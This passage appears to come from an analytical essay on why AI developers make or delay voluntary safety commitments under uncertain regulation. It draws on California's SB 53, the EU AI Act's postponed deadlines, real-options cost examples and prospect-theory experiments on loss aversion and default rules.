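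The match was incomplete. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Large developers must also regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. They must follow their own frameworks and, within 30 days of a material change to one, publish the new version with a justification.

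Because the law requires companies to follow their own frameworks, a company with a detailed, demanding framework can break the law in more ways than a company with a vague one. Firms that expect other states to adopt the same model therefore have a reason to promise less. They may well expect this, since the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states.

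SB 53 is also evidence against the idea that voluntary action prevents legislation. The legislature found that some developers' reporting was neither consistent nor sufficient and that mandatory reporting was therefore necessary, so the leading companies' promises became a reason to bind everyone else. A company that had published its framework to prevent a law would count this as a failure, but Anthropic had asked for such a law. The frameworks' effect on the outcome is less clear. Newsom had just vetoed a stricter bill, so the legislature might have settled on transparency rules even if no company had published anything.

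### Whose costs the law raises

A less flattering explanation for Anthropic's support is that established companies gain when the law makes everyone do what they already do. In the example, a developer that has already spent 10 on a matching programme pays nothing more when the rule arrives, while a rival starting from scratch pays 12. If the rival's yearly revenue is 50, that is almost a quarter of it. Economists call this strategy raising rivals' costs. *Hedging*, Marcus and Malen's chapter on how organisations respond to government mandates, lists shutting out competitors among the benefits that can lead firms to embrace regulation.

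The blog AI Central argues that if Congress turned the White House accord of September 2026 into law, the six signatories would have written the rules in advance, and smaller developers and makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, would have to build the required controls from nothing. It also reports that Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, has described the companies' safety campaign as a moat against competitors. The blog probably overstates how ready the signatories were when it claims that all of them already ran the four layers of control the accord asks for. In December the companies accepted an end-of-year deadline for hiring their auditors and forming their internal teams, which suggests that some had yet to do so.

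SB 53 fits the charge poorly because it spares most small companies. Its full duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Smaller developers above the computing threshold publish a shorter report and must still report critical incidents. Those below it have no duties under this part of the law. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, legislators dropped the audit requirement and raised the revenue line from $100 million to answer opponents' concerns. Audits would have been a more effective barrier because much of their cost is likely to be the same for small and large companies.

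Judging by its supporters, the bill also doesn't look like an industry plot. Anthropic was the only frontier developer the committee named as a supporter. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, and three more business associations, including the Computer & Communications Industry Association, opposed it unless amended. The committee cautioned that some of these positions might be out of date because the latest amendments were only days old.

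The protection for small companies may not last. The findings suggest that smaller companies' models could pose catastrophic risks in future and might then need additional legislation. Starting by 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions that determine who is covered.

Supporters of company-led rules reply that tested practice makes better law. Legislators can see what a working practice costs and whether companies can follow it, which they can't do with an untested requirement. This is a good argument that such rules are feasible, but it doesn't show that they are adequate, because companies choose practices that suit them. The amendments to SB 53 also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, or 0.2% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. On this evidence, the large developers benefited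 mainly from how little SB 53 required of them, more than from any burden it placed on their rivals.

### Power companies that did not wait

Power companies have strong reasons to wait for clear rules before building a plant, because plants are expensive, last for decades and are nearly impossible to convert to other uses. When the EU introduced its Emissions Trading Scheme, which requires power companies to hold a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, the companies could not be sure how many permits later rounds would provide or who would get them for free.

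*Regulatory Uncertainty* (Hoffmann, Trautmann and Hamprecht, 2009) is a case study of how German power companies responded to uncertain regulation, covering 80% of the country's power generation industry. It found that companies did not necessarily postpone investment, even though the uncertainty was high and tended to resolve in jumps rather than gradually. According to the study, those that invested anyway did so to secure resources that would help them compete, to use complementary resources they already had, and to relieve pressure from outside institutions.

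Each reason corresponds to a number in the example. A resource that rivals could take first, such as a good site for a plant, increases what a firm loses by waiting. Existing resources that fit the new project bring the cost below 10. Outside pressure adds to the early benefit of 3, and raising that benefit to 6 lowers the threshold for m from 0.5 to 0.2.

AI developers have similar reasons to act early. Few people know how to test a model for dangerous abilities, so a company that hires them now leaves fewer for its rivals. Large developers already have security teams and computing power that they can use for safety testing. They also face pressure from customers, governments and their own employees.

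Hoffmann and colleagues identified conditions in which the steps a company takes to satisfy outsiders can be part of its real business, although critics often assume such steps are only for show. A safety commitment made under public pressure could likewise be a real investment.

A case study can show that companies sometimes invest despite uncertainty, but not how much more they would have invested without it. Larger datasets suggest that firms tend to delay. *Corporate investment decisions under political uncertainty*, a study of firms in Germany, found that investment ratios were 10.5% lower in years with state elections. Firms cut investment to expand capacity, which is hard to reverse, but not other investment. They seemed to allow for the election when they planned and rarely revised those plans later. Schwark (2009), in *The influence of regulatory uncertainty on investments*, cites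 work by Bittlingmayer on more than 21 major American industry groups between 1947 and 1991, which measured regulatory uncertainty by antitrust enforcement. Firms invested less when that uncertainty was higher.

A German survey suggests that delay is much more common among large firms. The Cologne Institute for Economic Research found that 9.1% of all companies had postponed investment because of energy policy, compared with 36.2% of those with a turnover above €50 million, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Energy policy uncertainty delays some companies' investments in Germany* (2017). Larger companies are probably more likely to have projects that depend on a single policy decision.

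Political influence may also affect whether firms wait for the rules. *Regulatory Uncertainty and Nonmarket Capabilities*, a study of electricity generators, tested whether companies better at dealing with governments were less likely to hold back investment. This ability was significantly related to the investments companies said they might make, but there was little sign of a link with investments they had actually cut. Companies can say they might invest without committing to it, so this is weak support for the idea that firms use influence instead of waiting.

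The German findings are consistent with each other if the effect of uncertainty depends on the type of investment. Election uncertainty held back the purchases that were hardest to reverse. For an AI developer, hiring testers is easier to reverse than building a secure facility to a particular government's specification, so uncertainty should delay the facility more than the hiring.

### Hedging

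Companies can also prepare in ways that limit the damage from a wrong guess. *Firms, Regulatory Uncertainty, and the Natural Environment* (Marcus, Aragon-Correa and Pinkse, 2011) describes five ways to cope with uncertain rules. A company can bet on the most likely rule, take steps that work under several rules, delay, make a large bet with a fallback, or try to influence the rule. Betting on one outcome suits a company that can forecast the rule or estimate its odds. A company that endorsed SB 53 while already following much of it was both committing early and trying to influence the rule.

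Now suppose a flexible programme costs 12 instead of 10, but only 4 to adapt if the rule takes another form. After subtracting the early benefit of 3, its average cost is 9 + 4(1 − m), where m is the probability that the rule takes the expected form.

| Chance of a match (m) | Wait | Commit to one design | Commit to a flexible design | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 12 | 15 | 12.2 | Wait |
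| 0.4 | 12 | 13 | 11.4 | Flexible design |
| 0.8 | 12 | 9 | 9.8 | One design |

The flexible design is cheapest when m is between 0.25 and about 0.67. Without it, a firm with m at 0.4 would wait, so flexibility can lead a firm to commit now. But Marcus and colleagues warn that only large companies can afford to prepare for several outcomes at once. Their example is electric utilities, which invest in coal, gas, wind and nuclear power together, while a solar start-up has to make one bet at a time. Flexibility therefore favours the largest AI developers, whatever lawmakers intend.

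They also warn that delay can cost more than a rushed build. When the price of oil rose by 400% within weeks in the early 1970s, American carmakers waited. They then needed years to design smaller cars and lost customers to foreign competitors. But the carmakers misjudged a market rather than a regulator, and a developer that waits for a safety law loses customers only if buyers care about safety in the meantime.

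Waiting can also reveal a cheaper way to comply. Marcus and Malen describe how legislators expected the 1990 amendments to the American Clean Air Act to make coal-fired power plants install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke. Many plants instead bought low-sulphur coal from Wyoming because it was cheaper. A plant that had installed scrubbers in anticipation would have spent more than one that waited and switched coal.

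Their chapter also uses hedging in a broader sense, to describe how companies that face many rules in many places resist some while embracing others. xAI, for example, published a safety framework and signed the White House accord, but it also sued over Colorado's AI Act. Each step makes sense for a company that wants credit for safety under light rules and fears heavy ones. Observers who judge a developer's attitude to regulation from a single endorsement or lawsuit will often misread it. Marcus and Malen add that companies that hold out long enough may never have to comply fully, since courts and officials often weaken laws after they pass.

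### The EU's postponed deadline

The EU's AI Act offers an unusually clear example of companies benefiting from waiting. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and many of these duties were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for one group of systems and 2 August 2028 for another, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

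A company that had done nothing gained at least 16 months. At a discount rate of 10%, delaying a cost by 16 months reduces its present value in August 2026 by about 12%. The extra time also removes the rush, so in the example waiting now costs about 8.8 instead of 12. A company that had already prepared is ahead only if its work has more than about a 0.8 chance of fitting the final requirements, compared with 0.5 before.

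Technical standards are the main reason to doubt that early work will fit the final rules. Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues (2026), in *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes*, note that the Act leaves the details to European standards that the Commission has yet to adopt. They cite studies in which firms responded to this uncertainty with hesitant investment and uneven preparation. But they argue that some uncertainty is useful, because developers and auditors have to work out what an abstract requirement means in practice, and regulators learn from their attempts. If so, companies that wait will benefit from lessons that others paid to learn.

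This does not show that waiting was the better decision at the time. The Commission had proposed the package in November 2025, but a company that relied on the proposal would have been in breach within days if the final vote had slipped. The delay also didn't help developers of the most capable models, because the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August as planned.

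Most companies had not necessarily chosen to wait, either. *From Obligation to Specification* (Lai, Giesselbach and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 15 professionals, mostly in German, with a questionnaire that closed in March 2026. Fourteen rated the AI Act as at least rather important for their organisation or projects. Six said their organisations were experimenting with implementation or adapting processes, four said theirs were only monitoring developments, and one said the requirements were fully in place. Nearly half spent under ten hours a month mapping and checking legal obligations, including those under the AI Act.

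Some of these respondents feared large rework costs if they found problems late, which is the rush premium in the example. But several said that daily delivery work left no capacity for the Act. From outside, a company that is too busy to prepare looks the same as one that has calculated the option value of waiting. The five respondents in high-risk projects, whose duties the EU postponed, scored 40 out of 100 on readiness, compared with 60 for the rest.

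The sample is far too small to describe European industry. The researchers recruited through their own networks and expected to attract organisations already interested in the Act, so other firms may be even less prepared. They also ran ten interviews before the survey. They cite an earlier study of 23 organisations, in which interviewees, especially from smaller companies, complained about the tight deadlines and high costs of AI standards. Neither study measured what early and late preparers spent, so neither can show who gained.

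### Projects that companies dropped

If uncertain law made companies hold back, some would presumably abandon AI projects because of it. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) examines why organisations abandon AI projects, using 91 abandoned systems from a public database of AI incidents and controversies and 17 cases that practitioners reported in an anonymous survey. In 12 of those 17, the organisation had dropped the project. In the other five, it went ahead although the practitioner thought it should have stopped.

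Legal or regulatory concerns contributed to 37 of the 91 public cases but only one of the 17 from practitioners, who mostly blamed technical problems in development (14 cases), lack of resources (9) and organisational difficulties (9). The gap is probably due to the different sources. The public cases come from a database of controversies, and companies had already released 85% of the systems in it before abandoning them, so a regulator or journalist had often noticed them. Practitioners mostly described projects that were never released to the public.

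Even the 37 cases provide little evidence about how companies respond to uncertainty. Companies were mostly reacting to existing laws, especially data protection rules and rules for particular fields, such as bans on discrimination in housing and hiring, rather than guessing about future ones. The systems were also ordinary products, such as chatbots and fraud detectors, so the study can't show whether a frontier developer would postpone a safety commitment.

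Many of the dropped projects may only be delayed. Chappidi and Singh excluded many public cases because the company had only paused the system or brought it back in another form. Uber, for example, stopped its self-driving cars in Tempe but later continued operating in Pittsburgh. Several practitioners said their organisations would probably return to an abandoned project if they had more staff, more time or a better partner. The paper quotes no practitioner who gave clearer law as a condition.

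## Loss aversion and how the choice is framed

The calculations so far treat paying 10 for certain and running a 50% chance of paying 20 as equally bad, because both cost 10 on average. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued in *Prospect theory* (1979) that most people do not see them as equal. People tend to gamble to avoid a sure loss, though they tend to prefer a sure gain to a gamble.

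A voluntary safety commitment resembles a sure loss because the company pays now to avoid a cost it may never face. If the people who run AI companies choose as Kahneman and Tversky's subjects did, some will bet that no law will pass, even when committing would cost slightly less on average.

### How the theory scores a choice

In prospect theory, people do not judge an outcome by the total wealth it leaves them with. They count it as a gain or a loss from a reference point, usually their present position. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, estimated how much each gain or loss matters:

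a gain of x scores x^0.88

a loss of x scores −2.25 × x^0.88

Because the exponent is below 1, each extra unit matters less than the one before, so losing 20 is less than twice as bad as losing 10. The loss weight of 2.25 means that a loss counts 2.25 times as much as a gain of the same size, which is loss aversion.

People also seem to replace probabilities with decision weights. For a loss with probability p, the weight is

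w(p) = p^0.69 / (p^0.69 + (1 − p)^0.69)^(1/0.69).

A 5% chance gets a weight of about 0.11, and a 50% chance gets about 0.45. So people act as if an unlikely loss were more likely than it is and an even chance were slightly less than even. The value of a simple gamble is the outcome's score multiplied by the weight of its probability.

These parameters are medians from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who each spent three one-hour sessions choosing between gambles and sure amounts. The typical student found a 5% chance of losing $100 as bad as a sure loss of $8, and a 50% chance as bad as a sure loss of $42. Each student received $25 regardless of their choices. Tversky and Kahneman cite a larger study by Camerer, in which people who played out a gamble gave essentially the same answers as people who did not.

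### Three options with the same average cost

Suppose a developer can pay 10 now for a commitment that also covers whatever a later rule demands. Waiting carries a 50% chance of costing 20 if the expected rule is moderate, or a 5% chance of costing 200 if it is severe. In both cases, waiting costs 10 on average, the same as committing now.

| Option | Score of the loss | Decision weight | Value |
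|---|---|---|---|
| Pay 10 for certain | −17.1 | 1 | −17.1 |
| 50% chance of paying 20 | −31.4 | 0.4540 | −14.3 |
| 5% chance of paying 200 | −238.3 | 0.1114 | −26.6 |

The developer gambles when facing the moderate rule, because it values gambling at −14.3 and committing at −17.1, but it commits to avoid the severe rule. When the chance of loss is 50%, the shape of the value function and the low decision weight both favour gambling. When the chance is 5%, the value function still favours gambling, but the decision weight is more than double the probability of the loss, and this effect is larger. The developer would accept a certain loss of at most about 8.2 to avoid the moderate rule and as much as 16.5 to avoid the severe one.

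If the average cost stays at 10 while the chance of a rule varies, the developer switches from committing to waiting at about 25%. It would commit at 12%, the success rate of all state AI bills, and wait at 60%, the rate for the frontier bills. Lyon and Maxwell's model gave the same reversal, but there it resulted from how much campaigners would demand.

The prediction for severe rules is the less reliable of the two. The weighting formula fits best between 5% and 95%, and Tversky and Kahneman warn that people may greatly overweight very small chances or ignore them. A developer that treats a 5% chance of a severe rule as zero will spend nothing to avoid it.

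Loss aversion doesn't change the ranking in this example. All three options are losses, so the loss weight of 2.25 multiplies every value equally. Without it, the values are −7.6, −6.3 and −11.8, in the same order.

### When a commitment also brings gains

The loss weight matters when a commitment has both costs and benefits. In the baseline model, a developer whose commitment costs 10 can ignore Congress if the commitment also brings in 10 from customers and insurers. If the developer counts the cost as a loss and the new business as a separate gain, the gain must be about 25, which is 2.25^(1/0.88) times the cost.

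This depends on how the company compares costs and benefits. A company that subtracts the cost from the benefit before judging the result would accept a benefit of 12, because it sees a small net gain. The less favourable method, judging the cost and benefit separately, is more likely when safety has its own budget and another department gets credit for new sales.

Tversky and Kahneman found a similar ratio when they offered 50-50 bets. The typical student wanted a possible gain of $101 to accept a possible loss of $50, and $280 to accept a possible loss of $150.

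Later estimates of the loss weight are mostly lower. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.955. Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky's Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024) compares this with two earlier reviews. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart estimated 1.31 from 17 studies of financial lotteries, and Neumann and Böckenholt estimated 1.49 to 1.73 for consumers choosing between brands. At a weight of 1.31, the benefit would have to be about 14 instead of 25, so the size of the effect on a commitment is quite uncertain.

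Loss aversion also affects which incentives would work. AI Frontiers' *Catalytic Regulation* proposes encouraging AI safety through tax credits and government purchasing instead of mandates. If a commitment costs 10, a tax credit of 10 cancels the cost and leaves the developer with no loss. A government contract that brings a separate profit of 10 scores 7.6, and the cost scores −17.1, for a total of −9.5. The two incentives are worth the same amount of money, but a loss-averse developer would accept only the tax credit.

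A whistleblowing experiment suggests something similar. Oelrich (2019), in *Making regulation fit by taking irrationality into account*, asked 39 university students how willing they would be to report fraud under different rewards and penalties. A possible loss reduced their willingness more than an equal gain raised it, so he recommends that laws protect whistleblowers before rewarding them. Like AI companies, the students did not know the odds of each outcome.

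### What the firm compares itself with

A change in the reference point can reverse the decision, even when the amounts of money stay the same. In the example above, the developer starts from the unregulated present, so it counts every cost as a loss and gambles against the moderate rule.

Now suppose the developer has accepted that the moderate rule will come and thinks of its cost of 20 as spent. Committing costs 10, so it feels like a sure gain of 10, which scores 7.6. Waiting feels like a 50% chance of gaining 20. Tversky and Kahneman's weighting parameter for gains is 0.61, which gives a 50% chance a weight of 0.42, so waiting scores 5.9 and the developer commits.

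Employees who want a bigger safety budget seem to argue along these lines. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of research on companies, finds that staff often cite existing and expected regulation to win support inside the firm. They present responsible AI work as a condition of operating in regulated markets instead of an optional ethical exercise. This may shift managers' reference point from the present to the expected law. Or it may simply inform them about a risk they had overlooked, which would also influence a company that only wanted to minimise costs.

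A developer may also compare itself with a rival. Suppose the rival waits and the moderate rule would cost either company 20 if it had not committed. If the developer also waits, the two stay level whether or not the rule comes, which scores 0. If it commits, it ends up 10 ahead when the rule comes and 10 behind when it doesn't. At even odds, committing scores about −4.6, so the developer waits.

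If the rival has committed, the developer commits too, because committing keeps it level with the rival while waiting becomes an even bet. A loss-averse company that measures itself against a rival therefore tends to copy it. The table shows how likely the rule must be for the developer to commit while its rival waits, and how large a separate benefit must be to justify a cost of 10. A company that minimised its average costs would need only a 50% chance of the rule in the first case and a benefit of 10 in the second. The table keeps the exponent and decision weights at Tversky and Kahneman's estimates.

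| Source of the loss weight | Loss weight | Chance of a rule needed to commit first | Benefit needed to offset a cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman | 2.25 | 79% | 25 |
| Brown and colleagues | 1.955 | 75% | 21 |
| Walasek and colleagues, in Healthcare Economist | 1.31 | 63% | 14 |

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a report card from an advocacy group, says that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally as their models approach danger thresholds. Some cited conditions that depend on competitors' actions. A loss-averse company that judges its gains and losses relative to its rivals would add such conditions. But a company without loss aversion might add them too, because pausing loses more customers when competitors carry on.

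The freedom to choose a reference point is also the theory's main weakness. If a developer signed the White House accord, a researcher can say that its reference point was the expected law, and if another developer didn't sign, that its reference point was the present situation. Tversky and Kahneman acknowledged that there was no formal theory of how people frame their choices. The theory predicts a company's behaviour only if researchers can establish the company's reference point before they see its decision.

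### Managers and officials

People with professional experience of risk also depart from average-cost reasoning. Tversky and Kahneman asked 156 money managers at a workshop to choose between bets on the next day's change in the Dow Jones share index. Most (68%) preferred a certain $25,000 to a bet that could pay $75,000, $25,000 or nothing. They then removed the same $25,000 from one of the outcomes in both options, so that neither was certain, and 77% preferred the riskier option. The change should not affect someone who chooses consistently, but 53% of the managers switched from the safe option to the risky one.

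This shows that managers value certainty when they stand to gain. For losses, Tversky and Kahneman cite a 1989 study by Wehrung in which experienced oil executives made choices involving large hypothetical sums. Their choices fit the whole pattern the theory predicts, including taking risks when losses were likely.

Evidence from company accounts is harder to interpret. In 1980 the management scholar Edward Bowman reported that, within most industries, companies with lower average profits also had more variable profits. Some researchers took this to mean that companies performing below their targets take risks to catch up, as prospect theory would suggest. But one very bad year both lowers a company's average and makes its profits more variable, so the pattern can arise without any such risk-taking. Causation can also run the other way, from risky strategies to poor results.

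Regulators behave much like the students. Szkudlarek (2021), in *Choice Preferences in the Process of Making Regulatory Decisions*, put the moderate-rule choice to 29 senior officials at Poland's telecoms regulator. They could accept a certain loss of 10 million zloty for consumers or take a 50% chance of losing 20 million, and 83% took the gamble. So did eight of ten telecoms regulators from across the EU. When the same amounts were gains, most officials in both groups chose the certain gain. Of the Polish officials who described themselves as risk-averse, 80% still gambled on the loss.

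*Implications of behavioural economics for public regulation* (Szkudlarek, 2025) reports a similar experiment with 264 officials at Poland's telecoms and energy regulators and 102 people who did not work in regulation. About 75% of the officials chose to gamble when facing a loss, compared with 79% of the others. Participants also chose between two even bets that could help or harm, one with twice the stakes of the other. The smaller bet was chosen by 69% of the telecoms officials and 78% of the energy officials, compared with 47% of the other participants. Their caution fits loss aversion, but ordinary risk aversion would produce the same choice.

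These results bear on how likely companies are to be regulated as well as on how companies decide. An official who counts a rule's burden on industry as a sure loss may delay acting against a harm that has a roughly even chance of happening, but act sooner against an unlikely catastrophe. However, the officials in both experiments made hypothetical choices about other people's money, and did so alone, without ministers or lobbyists present.

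### Whether companies correct the bias

Committees review companies' large decisions, shareholders watch the results, and competitors take business from companies that make expensive mistakes. Economists often argue that these checks remove individual biases.

Committees may amplify a bias that most of their members share. Suppose 75% of managers would gamble when facing a likely loss, the same share as among the Polish officials. If five of them vote independently, the majority will choose the gamble about 90% of the time. Discussion could help, especially if someone from finance points out that the options cost the same on average, but it could also make the group more committed to the choice most members already preferred.

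Shareholders who own stock in many companies have good reason to want the lowest average cost. But they rarely see a company's estimate of how likely a rule is, so they cannot easily tell a biased decision from a sensible one based on different odds.

Competition corrects a bias only to the extent that the bias costs firms money. A developer that refuses to pay 9 to avoid the moderate rule wastes 1 on average, while one that pays 16 to avoid the severe rule wastes 6, so competition should correct over-insurance more quickly than gambling. It also takes many decisions to distinguish bad judgement from bad luck. A developer might face only a few major AI laws in a decade, and gambling against a 50% chance succeeds half the time.

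People can also use their own loss aversion to motivate themselves. In Tontrup and Sprigman's *Bias-Self-Management and the Role of Autonomy in Motivating Contract Performance*, workers who could choose whether their contract framed pay as a gain or as a possible loss chose the loss framing to make themselves work harder. A company could do something similar by publishing a strict safety framework, so that abandoning it later would feel like a loss. The weakened pause pledges suggest that this loss is often too small to make a company keep its promise.

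### Telling loss aversion apart from other motives

A company may decline to commit simply because it has calculated that committing costs too much, and another may commit because it dislikes uncertainty in general. These motives lead to different choices in the three-option example, where committing costs 10 and both rules cost 10 on average.

| Type of company | 50% chance of a rule costing 20 | 5% chance of a rule costing 200 | Does the reference point matter? |
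|---|---|---|---|
| Minimises average cost | Indifferent | Indifferent | No |
| Averse to risk | Commits | Commits | No |
| Minimises average cost, but can lose at most 50 | Indifferent | Waits | No |
| Follows prospect theory, starting from the present | Waits | Commits | Yes |

If bankruptcy caps a company's losses at 50, the company waits. The severe rule then costs it 5% of 50, or 2.5 on average, much less than the 10 it would pay to commit. A small AI developer might therefore sensibly ignore an unlikely but ruinous law, while prospect theory predicts that it would overpay to avoid one. If small developers ignore such laws, their behaviour alone would not show whether they are being rational or treating small chances as zero.

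Risk aversion and loss aversion are also easy to confuse when the stakes are small. Risk aversion is usually explained by the idea that money matters more to people who have less of it. A company with billions in revenue is hardly poorer after losing a million, so it should be nearly neutral about an even bet of that size. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people in their experiments weighed gains and losses too differently for this idea to explain. If a very large developer turned down small bets that were clearly profitable on average, loss aversion would be a better explanation than risk aversion, unless managers were protecting their own bonuses or jobs.

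### Testing it on AI developers

There appears to be no published test of loss aversion among the people who run AI companies, though researchers have tested how managers react to news of AI regulation (see the section on government signals). The closest experiment is *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), in which online participants played the role of companies competing in pairs in an AI race.

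In each round, each player chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The leader won a prize of 100, or the players split it if they tied. Winners then risked a setback that wiped out all their earnings. The risk rose with the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

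Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference to players' choices, and their attitudes to risk, measured beforehand, did not predict Unsafe choices. The researchers had expected a higher maximum to make players more careful and risk attitudes to affect their choices. After finding neither effect, they looked for other patterns among the 338 participants. In their fullest model, a player who had just chosen Safe and was level in the race had nearly twice the odds of choosing Unsafe if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. When both had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter.

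Players who fell behind seemed to take more risks to avoid a loss, as if they used their rival's position as a reference point. But the effect of position was only just significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the model left out the player's first move. The rules of the game may also explain the effect more simply. Only winners and tied players faced the setback, so a player who expected to lose had little reason to avoid Unsafe choices. The game also had no regulator, so it could not test how players respond to a possible law.

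A better test would ask people who make release and policy decisions at AI developers to choose among the three options. Researchers would randomly assign each person to one of four descriptions of the same costs. In one there is no law yet, in another the company has already budgeted for a law, and in the other two a rival has either committed or waited. The instructions would say that the rival's choice doesn't affect sales, to rule out ordinary competitive reasons for copying it. A company that minimises costs should choose the same way under all four descriptions, and one that is only risk-averse should always commit. Choices that changed with the description in the directions worked out above would be strong evidence for reference points. Small 50-50 bets would then measure the loss weight separately.

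Some participants would decide alone and others in committees of five, to check whether groups correct the bias. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 75% of people gambling, the study would need nearly 60 people deciding alone for each description, or more than 230 in total, plus the committees. Few companies train frontier models, so researchers would probably have to recruit from smaller developers too. Language models would be cheaper participants but poor substitutes. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reported that frontier models playing the AI race game followed extreme strategies and varied less than people did.

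## Default rules and ready-made ways to comply

Default rules often set the reference point from which a company measures its gains and losses. A default rule is a legal rule that applies to a party unless it takes a step to be governed by another. If a delivery company's contract does not mention late parcels, its state's law determines its liability for them. Similarly, an AI developer that joins no scheme and makes no promise still faces ordinary liability law.

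The claim that firms prefer default rules may mean that they keep whatever rule applies if they do nothing, or that they like a ready-made way to comply that a regulator has already approved. These two preferences often lead to opposite behaviour, because a firm usually has to opt in to the approved route. A firm that wants clear instructions signs a code of practice early, while an inert firm never signs. Legal scholars study a different question, which is where lawmakers should set the default.

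### Why people keep what they have

Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave 486 students, mostly first-year MBAs, a questionnaire about business and personal decisions. In one version of each question, all the options were new. In the others, one option was already in place. Some students had to invest an inheritance of cash, for example, while others inherited a portfolio that was already invested and could keep it or change it. Two formulas summarised the results, whether there were two, three or four options:

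share choosing an option already in place = 0.17 + 0.83 × its share in the neutral version

share choosing it when another option is in place = 0.83 × its share in the neutral version

Suppose that 60% of firms would make a safety commitment if neither choice were the default. The formulas predict that 50% will commit if they have to opt in, and 67% if they have to opt out. The bias was weaker when students strongly preferred one option, so the default should have less effect on a developer with firm views on safety. The students were also unpaid and had little at stake.

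Only about 3% of Harvard employees changed health insurance plans each year. Samuelson and Zeckhauser compared new employees with colleagues of the same age who had enrolled before 1980, when fewer plans were available. Among those aged 42 to 51, 23% of the new employees chose the long-established Blue Cross plan, compared with 43% of the earlier ones. Some of this persistence was probably sensible, since changing plans could mean changing doctors. When Blue Cross offered a cheaper plan that kept the choice of doctor, 466 employees, about 5% of everyone enrolled, moved to it from the standard plan in one year. People seem readier to switch to something that resembles what they have, which suggests that a code of practice will attract more developers if it resembles their existing safety frameworks.

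Korobkin (1998), in *The Status Quo Bias and Contract Default Rules*, tested whether legal defaults have the same effect. He asked 151 first-year law students to advise a delivery company on a contract with a large customer. In one scenario, the company's accountants estimated that full liability for late parcels would cost it up to $10 more per parcel than limited liability. Students told that limited liability was the default wanted at least $6.96 per parcel to give it up. Students told that full liability was the default would pay at most $4.46 per parcel to get the same limit. Both amounts measure the value of limited liability over full liability, so they should have been equal.

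To see how this would affect negotiations, Korobkin paired the answers from the two groups. Without the bias, about half of the pairs should have agreed to change the default, but the students' answers allowed a deal in under 30%. In another scenario, about delays beyond the company's control, students wanted $302,000 to give up a legal excuse that others would pay only $78,000 to obtain.

The ratio between the two amounts was about 1.6 in the first scenario and 3.9 in the second. The default may have mattered more in the second because students had no estimate of the cost. In an earlier experiment by Stewart Schwab, negotiators knew exactly how many points each contract term was worth to them, and the default made no significant difference. Korobkin suspected that this certainty explained the result. AI developers can rarely put a reliable figure on the cost of a future rule, so they are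 closer to Korobkin's students than to Schwab's negotiators.

The students in Korobkin's study played lawyers advising an imaginary company, and none of them bargained with anyone. The study still has some relevance here because AI developers also take legal advice on whether to sign a code.

Companies can have good reasons to stay with a common rule. *Path Dependence in Corporate Contracting*, by Kahan and Klausner, considers herd behaviour and increasing returns alongside cognitive bias. A contract term has increasing returns when it becomes more useful as more companies adopt it, for instance because courts have already interpreted it. An official code could also become more useful once enough developers have signed it.

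### Defaults that make people speak up

Lawmakers often choose a majoritarian default, the rule that most parties would have agreed to, which saves those parties from having to negotiate it. In 1989 Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argued that lawmakers should sometimes set a penalty default instead, a rule that at least one party dislikes, so that this party reveals information to avoid it.

Their best-known example comes from *Hadley v Baxendale*, an 1854 English case. A carrier delivered a mill's broken crankshaft late, and the court refused to make the carrier pay for lost profits it could not have foreseen. This rule gives customers a reason to tell the carrier when a parcel is unusually urgent.

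Suppose 1% of parcels arrive late. Nine out of ten shippers lose 50 when a parcel is late, and the tenth loses 1,000. The carrier can guarantee on-time arrival for 5 per parcel. The guarantee is worth buying for the tenth shipper, whose average loss is 10 per parcel, but not for the others, whose average loss is 0.50.

If the carrier is fully liable by default, the tenth shipper does not declare its parcel because it already has cheap and complete cover. The carrier cannot tell the shippers apart, so it charges everyone the average loss of 1.45 and takes extra care with no parcel. If the default covers only the ordinary loss of 50, the tenth shipper pays 0.50 for cover and bears another 9.50 in losses on average. It does better by declaring the parcel and paying 5.

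Korobkin's results weaken the case for penalty defaults. If people value a term more because it is the default, some will accept an unattractive term when they should negotiate out of it. He concluded that lawmakers should rely less on penalty defaults and more on majoritarian defaults, defaults tailored to the parties, or refusing to enforce contracts that leave the point open.

A regulator can apply the same idea to companies by leaving firms that do nothing with the burden of proving compliance and offering an easier route to firms that come forward. The regulator then learns something about each firm from its choice. The EU's approach to general-purpose AI comes close to this design.

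### What the EU code offers

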